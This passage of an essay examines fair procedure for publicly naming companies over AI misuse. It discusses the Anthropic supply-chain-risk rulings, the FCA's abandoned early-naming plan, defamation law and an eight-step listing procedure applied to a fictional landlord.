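In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism. She also held that it had denied the company due process. The main concern in the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Once installed, the models do not change, and the company cannot reach them or shut them down. The government offered no contrary evidence, arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered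 that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, so no emergency justified skipping notice. The day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the label under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on a website that covers AI disputes, summarises the reasoning. Anthropic's motives did not matter under the broader definition. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions for ever. The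 majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On procedure, the majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Since the company had argued its case and failed to change the decision, the majority thought earlier notice would have made no difference.

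This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which different judges of the same court had refused, five weeks earlier, to assume that an earlier reply would have been useless. One difference is that Anthropic did eventually get to answer the evidence. But the official it was answering had already told the public that his decision was final, and avoiding that situation is the main reason to require a reply before publication. Even so, better procedure might not have changed the outcome, because it could have corrected the mistake about remote control but not settled the disagreement over who decides how the military uses the model.

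On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on the legal site Lawfare.

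The case offers little evidence of how much the label cost Anthropic. The government argued that the company had suffered no stigma because its revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended much of what the government did in March. Anthropic estimated that without the suspension it would lose billions of dollars in 2026, and several law firms had advised military contractors to reconsider working with it. The D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the other label, called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

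### Naming a company before the investigation ends

The British regulator whose announcements Armour and colleagues studied normally published a case only when it was over. In February 2024 its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed to name firms at the start of an investigation whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. Until then it had done so only in exceptional circumstances. The FCA hoped that naming firms early would encourage witnesses to come forward, reassure customers and deter other firms. A firm would have had about one day's notice before being named.

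Banks, ministers and parliamentary committees objected to the FCA's plan to name firms under investigation, mainly because many of its investigations end without any action. If 60 out of 100 ended that way and the regulator named all 100 firms at the start, most of the firms it named would never be accused. In November 2024 the FCA offered firms ten working days' notice and promised to consider the harm to them, but the opposition continued, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the plan. It kept some narrower powers, such as confirming an investigation that is already public and describing investigations without naming the firm.

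The FCA's retreat doesn't show that early naming is always wrong. When Ofcom opened its investigation of X over the Grok images, the conduct was already public, so the announcement added little that could turn out to be false.

A regulator can also get results without naming anyone as an offender. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported that ten AI developers had changed their practices after it supervised them. In supervision, a regulator raises its concerns directly with a company, which can answer them before they become findings. The report is the regulator's own account, and it has no comparison group to show what the developers would have done anyway. The changes also don't show that publicity is unnecessary, because a company that ignores a supervisor can expect a public investigation later.

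### Private accusers and defamation

Constitutional rules about hearings do not bind a newspaper, an auditor or a private registry. If one of them names the wrong company, the company's main remedy is to sue for defamation, and its chances of winning vary by country.

In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A large AI developer that takes part in public debate would probably count as a public figure. A small company that only uses an AI tool probably would not, and would usually have to show only carelessness. In England, a company must show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. The publisher then has to prove that the statement is true or establish another defence. One defence protects publication in the public interest, and judges considering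 it often ask whether the publisher sought the company's side.

A mistake by the credit reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet shows what can happen when nobody checks a claim with the party it names. In 1976 the agency told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction company in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A former employee of Greenmoss had filed, and the agency's 17-year-old assistant had confused the two. The agency did not check with Greenmoss, although it said it routinely did so. It sent the five subscribers a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985.

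Words such as "allegedly" offer an AI registry only limited protection. English law generally treats someone who repeats an allegation as having made it. Accurate reports of court proceedings are much safer in both countries, which favours a source like Charlotin's database of court decisions over one based on news articles.

Some countries also give a named party a right of reply. In France and Germany, a person named in the press can often require the publisher to print a response. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law of this kind, which covered newspapers' attacks on election candidates. American registries can still choose to let named parties reply. The AI Incident Database does, but only after the entry has appeared.

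### The case against full procedure

Harm continues while a fair procedure runs, so no sensible rule requires a full hearing in every case. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Lin applied to Anthropic. They weigh the interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. The test allows a short deadline in urgent cases. In Britain, Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself over Grok before it opened a public investigation. If people are in immediate danger, an agency can warn them about a product at once and decide who was at fault later.

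Notice can also give a guilty company time to hide evidence. The Defense Department argued this in *Hesai*, and the court accepted that the risk could justify withholding notice in some cases, but only if the government explained how notice would create that risk in the case at hand. Uber's concealment of its data breach shows that the risk is real. The usual solution is to collect the evidence before giving notice. *Gender Shades* completed its tests before the companies received the results, so they could not change the findings.

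Checking every case costs money, though often less than the errors it prevents. In the last section's invented example, a second check of 288 suspects cleared about 188 innocent parties but also 9 guilty ones. At $5,000 each, the checks would cost $1.44m. If a false listing cost an innocent company $200,000 on average, they would prevent $37.6m of harm. This comparison leaves out any further harm the 9 guilty parties might do, which could outweigh the savings if their systems were dangerous.

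The most serious objection to these procedures is that they help rich companies sue, because each step gives their lawyers something to contest. A registry with three employees cannot afford to fight a developer worth billions, so it may drop that developer's entry and keep those of smaller companies that do not sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on X. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. But a company can hurt its critics without winning in court. Media Matters, which X also sued in 2023, laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of legal attacks.

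Private accusers would gain little by withholding their evidence or refusing to print the named party's reply, since publishing both makes them harder to sue successfully. A better way to protect them is to make weak lawsuits cheaper to end. Many American states have laws that let a defendant seek early dismissal of a suit over speech on a public issue and recover legal costs, and the judge in the Center for Countering Digital Hate case applied California's. For government lists, the safeguard should be an appeal that small companies can afford. A rich company can already get a judge to review its listing, as Xiaomi did in two months. An affordable appeal would make the system fairer without making it much slower for anyone else.

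### A fair procedure for an AI list

The table sets out a procedure for a public list of companies that have misused AI and applies it to a fictional landlord, Calder Homes. In the example, forty-one people on disability benefits were turned down for flats after a computer program screened their applications. Calder stopped using the program in March, and an outside letting agent ran it from April under its own account, but the rejection letters carry Calder's logo.

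| Step | What the list-keeper does | What happens to Calder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | Publishes the conduct that leads to listing, the standard of proof and the consequences | The rules cover deployers whose systems unlawfully screen out disabled people |
| 2. Evidence | Records separately the proof of the event, of who controlled the system and of the cause | The letters prove the rejections, but only the logo suggests that Calder ran the program |
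| 3. Notice | Sends the draft entry and the evidence, and allows ten working days for a reply, or fewer if people are in danger | Calder receives the draft and copies of the letters with the applicants' names removed |
| 4. Reply | Checks the reply against a source that the party does not control | Calder sends its cancelled contract, and the program's seller confirms that the agent held the account |
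| 5. Review | Passes the file to someone who did not investigate it | The reviewer rejects the entry and opens a case against the agent, which gets its own notice |
| 6. Publication | Publishes the reasons, the party's reply and the conditions for removal | Calder's name does not appear |
| 7. Correction | Announces any error as prominently as the entry and tells everyone who received the list | Nothing needs correcting |
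| 8. Removal | Reviews entries every year, decides on requests by a deadline and allows an appeal to an outside body | The agent can leave the list once an independent test shows that it has fixed the fault |

If the list-keeper had gone straight from step 2 to step 6, tenants might have avoided Calder, and the agent could have kept rejecting disabled applicants for other landlords. Calder may still share some legal responsibility for an agent it hired, but that is a different accusation and would need its own evidence and notice.

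Calder cleared itself easily because it still had its contract. A smaller landlord might have had no documents to send, or might not have replied. The procedure protects such a landlord only if the reviewer makes the list-keeper prove who controlled the program and does not treat silence as an admission. The second *Kadi* judgment places a similar burden of proof on European authorities.
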